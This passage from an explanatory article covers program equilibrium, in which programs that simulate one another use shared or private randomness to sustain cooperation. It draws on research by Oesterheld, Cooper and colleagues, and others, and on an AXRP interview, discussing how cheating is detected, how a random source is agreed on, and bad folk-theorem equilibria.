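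More elaborate simulation-based programs can't solve the pirates' problem either, provided they don't punish others by running forever. Cooper and colleagues show that each program's random draw in effect puts it at some level, from which it can detect cheating only at lower levels. Suppose Pirate 1 is at level 5 or above at least three quarters of the time, but at level 6 or above less often than that, and she cheats at level 5 and above. To deter her, Pirate 2 has to detect her cheating at least three quarters of the time, so he must be at level 6 or above that often. But then he can cheat at those levels himself. To deter him, she would have to be at level 7 or above at least three quarters of the time, and she isn't even at level 6 or above that often.

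Private lists are enough in games where each player's action changes each player's score by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. Suppose defecting gains a player 5 points, and each of two others can take away 3. If the player defects with probability *q*, the expected gain is 5*q* and the expected loss is 6*q*(1 − ε), so defecting lowers the player's expected score as long as ε is below 1/6. The punishers don't have to act in the same game, because each penalty takes away 3 points whether or not the other punisher acts. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, so Oesterheld's original program needs no shared randomness there.

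### Agreeing on a source

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld, pointed out that the world has many public sources of randomness, and that it isn't obvious which one the players should use or how to turn it into numbers to compare with ε. Oesterheld agreed that this is a drawback of the newer programs. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still stop, but they no longer simulate a single repeated game.

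The result is worse if the programs choose different sources. In a note added to the transcript, Oesterheld corrected his interview answer, explaining that this would be equivalent to using private randomness. Each program would simulate a consistent history from its own source, but the histories would differ. He had called the simulated back-and-forth without shared randomness "complete fiction". In one program's simulation, two players might be punishing Alice together, while in the other's everybody is cooperating. In the real game, only one of them then punishes her. So a list that everyone can read is no better than a private one unless everyone uses it.

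The theorem for shared lists also requires programs to punish any program that uses private randomness. No program can always determine whether another's action depends on its private numbers, so the simulations only report whether the other program reads them. A program that simulates several others may also have to recognize when one of them is misbehaving only because it is punishing another for using private randomness.

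Filan thought this would be hard to agree on, since people might feel their private randomness is their own business. Oesterheld accepted that using private randomness shouldn't always be an offense, and suggested that it depends on how much harm private draws can do. If there are 20 things to steal and a thief picks one at random, the others may be able to stop the theft only by guarding the right one. In that case, they have reason to be suspicious of any private draw.

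He also considered a player who has to choose a password. If the player must use the shared list, everyone can predict the password and could log in and steal. In Bob's case, this prevented any cooperation, but in a program game, the other programs can deter a thief by punishing the theft. Filan added that the players might instead have settled on an equilibrium in which the theft happens.

The folk theorem allows bad equilibria as well as good ones. In one equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma above, one player gives every time while the other gives only 60% of the time. The first averages $1.80 and the second $3.40, and the first accepts this because refusing would leave both with $1. Oesterheld told AXRP that this gave him very mixed feelings about such theorems.

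### Where the random numbers come from

None of these models distinguishes physical from logical randomness. Kovařík and colleagues mention quantum generators as one reason Alice might be unable to predict a robot, but their proofs depend only on whether she can. In Cooper and colleagues' model, deterministic programs receive their random lists as input.

The theorem requires the shared list to be random when the players choose their programs, which matters if they try to use pi as the list. Suppose a cheater has already worked out that the list will begin 0.62, 0.35, 0.08. He can submit a program that defects if its list begins with 0.62 and otherwise cooperates. The other programs simulate his only on lists that begin with 0.35 or 0.08, so it cooperates in every simulation but defects in the actual game.

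To prevent this, the players could submit their programs and then choose by lottery where in pi the list begins. They could also agree to use digits of pi so far out that nobody can calculate them before the programs are final, though someone would still have to calculate them before the programs can run.

A program whose opponents can read its code could get private randomness as Colin does in matching pennies, by generating pseudorandom numbers from a short random seed, but the seed has to stay secret. If the seed is written in the code, every opponent can read it and generate the same numbers, so the program has to receive it separately after the players have submitted their code.

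Obtaining random numbers may also lower an agent's payoff. Hubáček and colleagues cite Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, who used rock-paper-scissors to show that a game may then have no equilibrium. When randomizing doesn't lower payoffs, an equilibrium always exists.

The question that Omega's bet raises also doesn't come up in these models, because the players choose their programs before the random numbers arrive, and a program can't back out of what its code requires. Oesterheld said the problem becomes less philosophical when we ask which code to submit instead of what a program should do when others are predicting it. He didn't think anyone had fully worked out how the two questions are connected.
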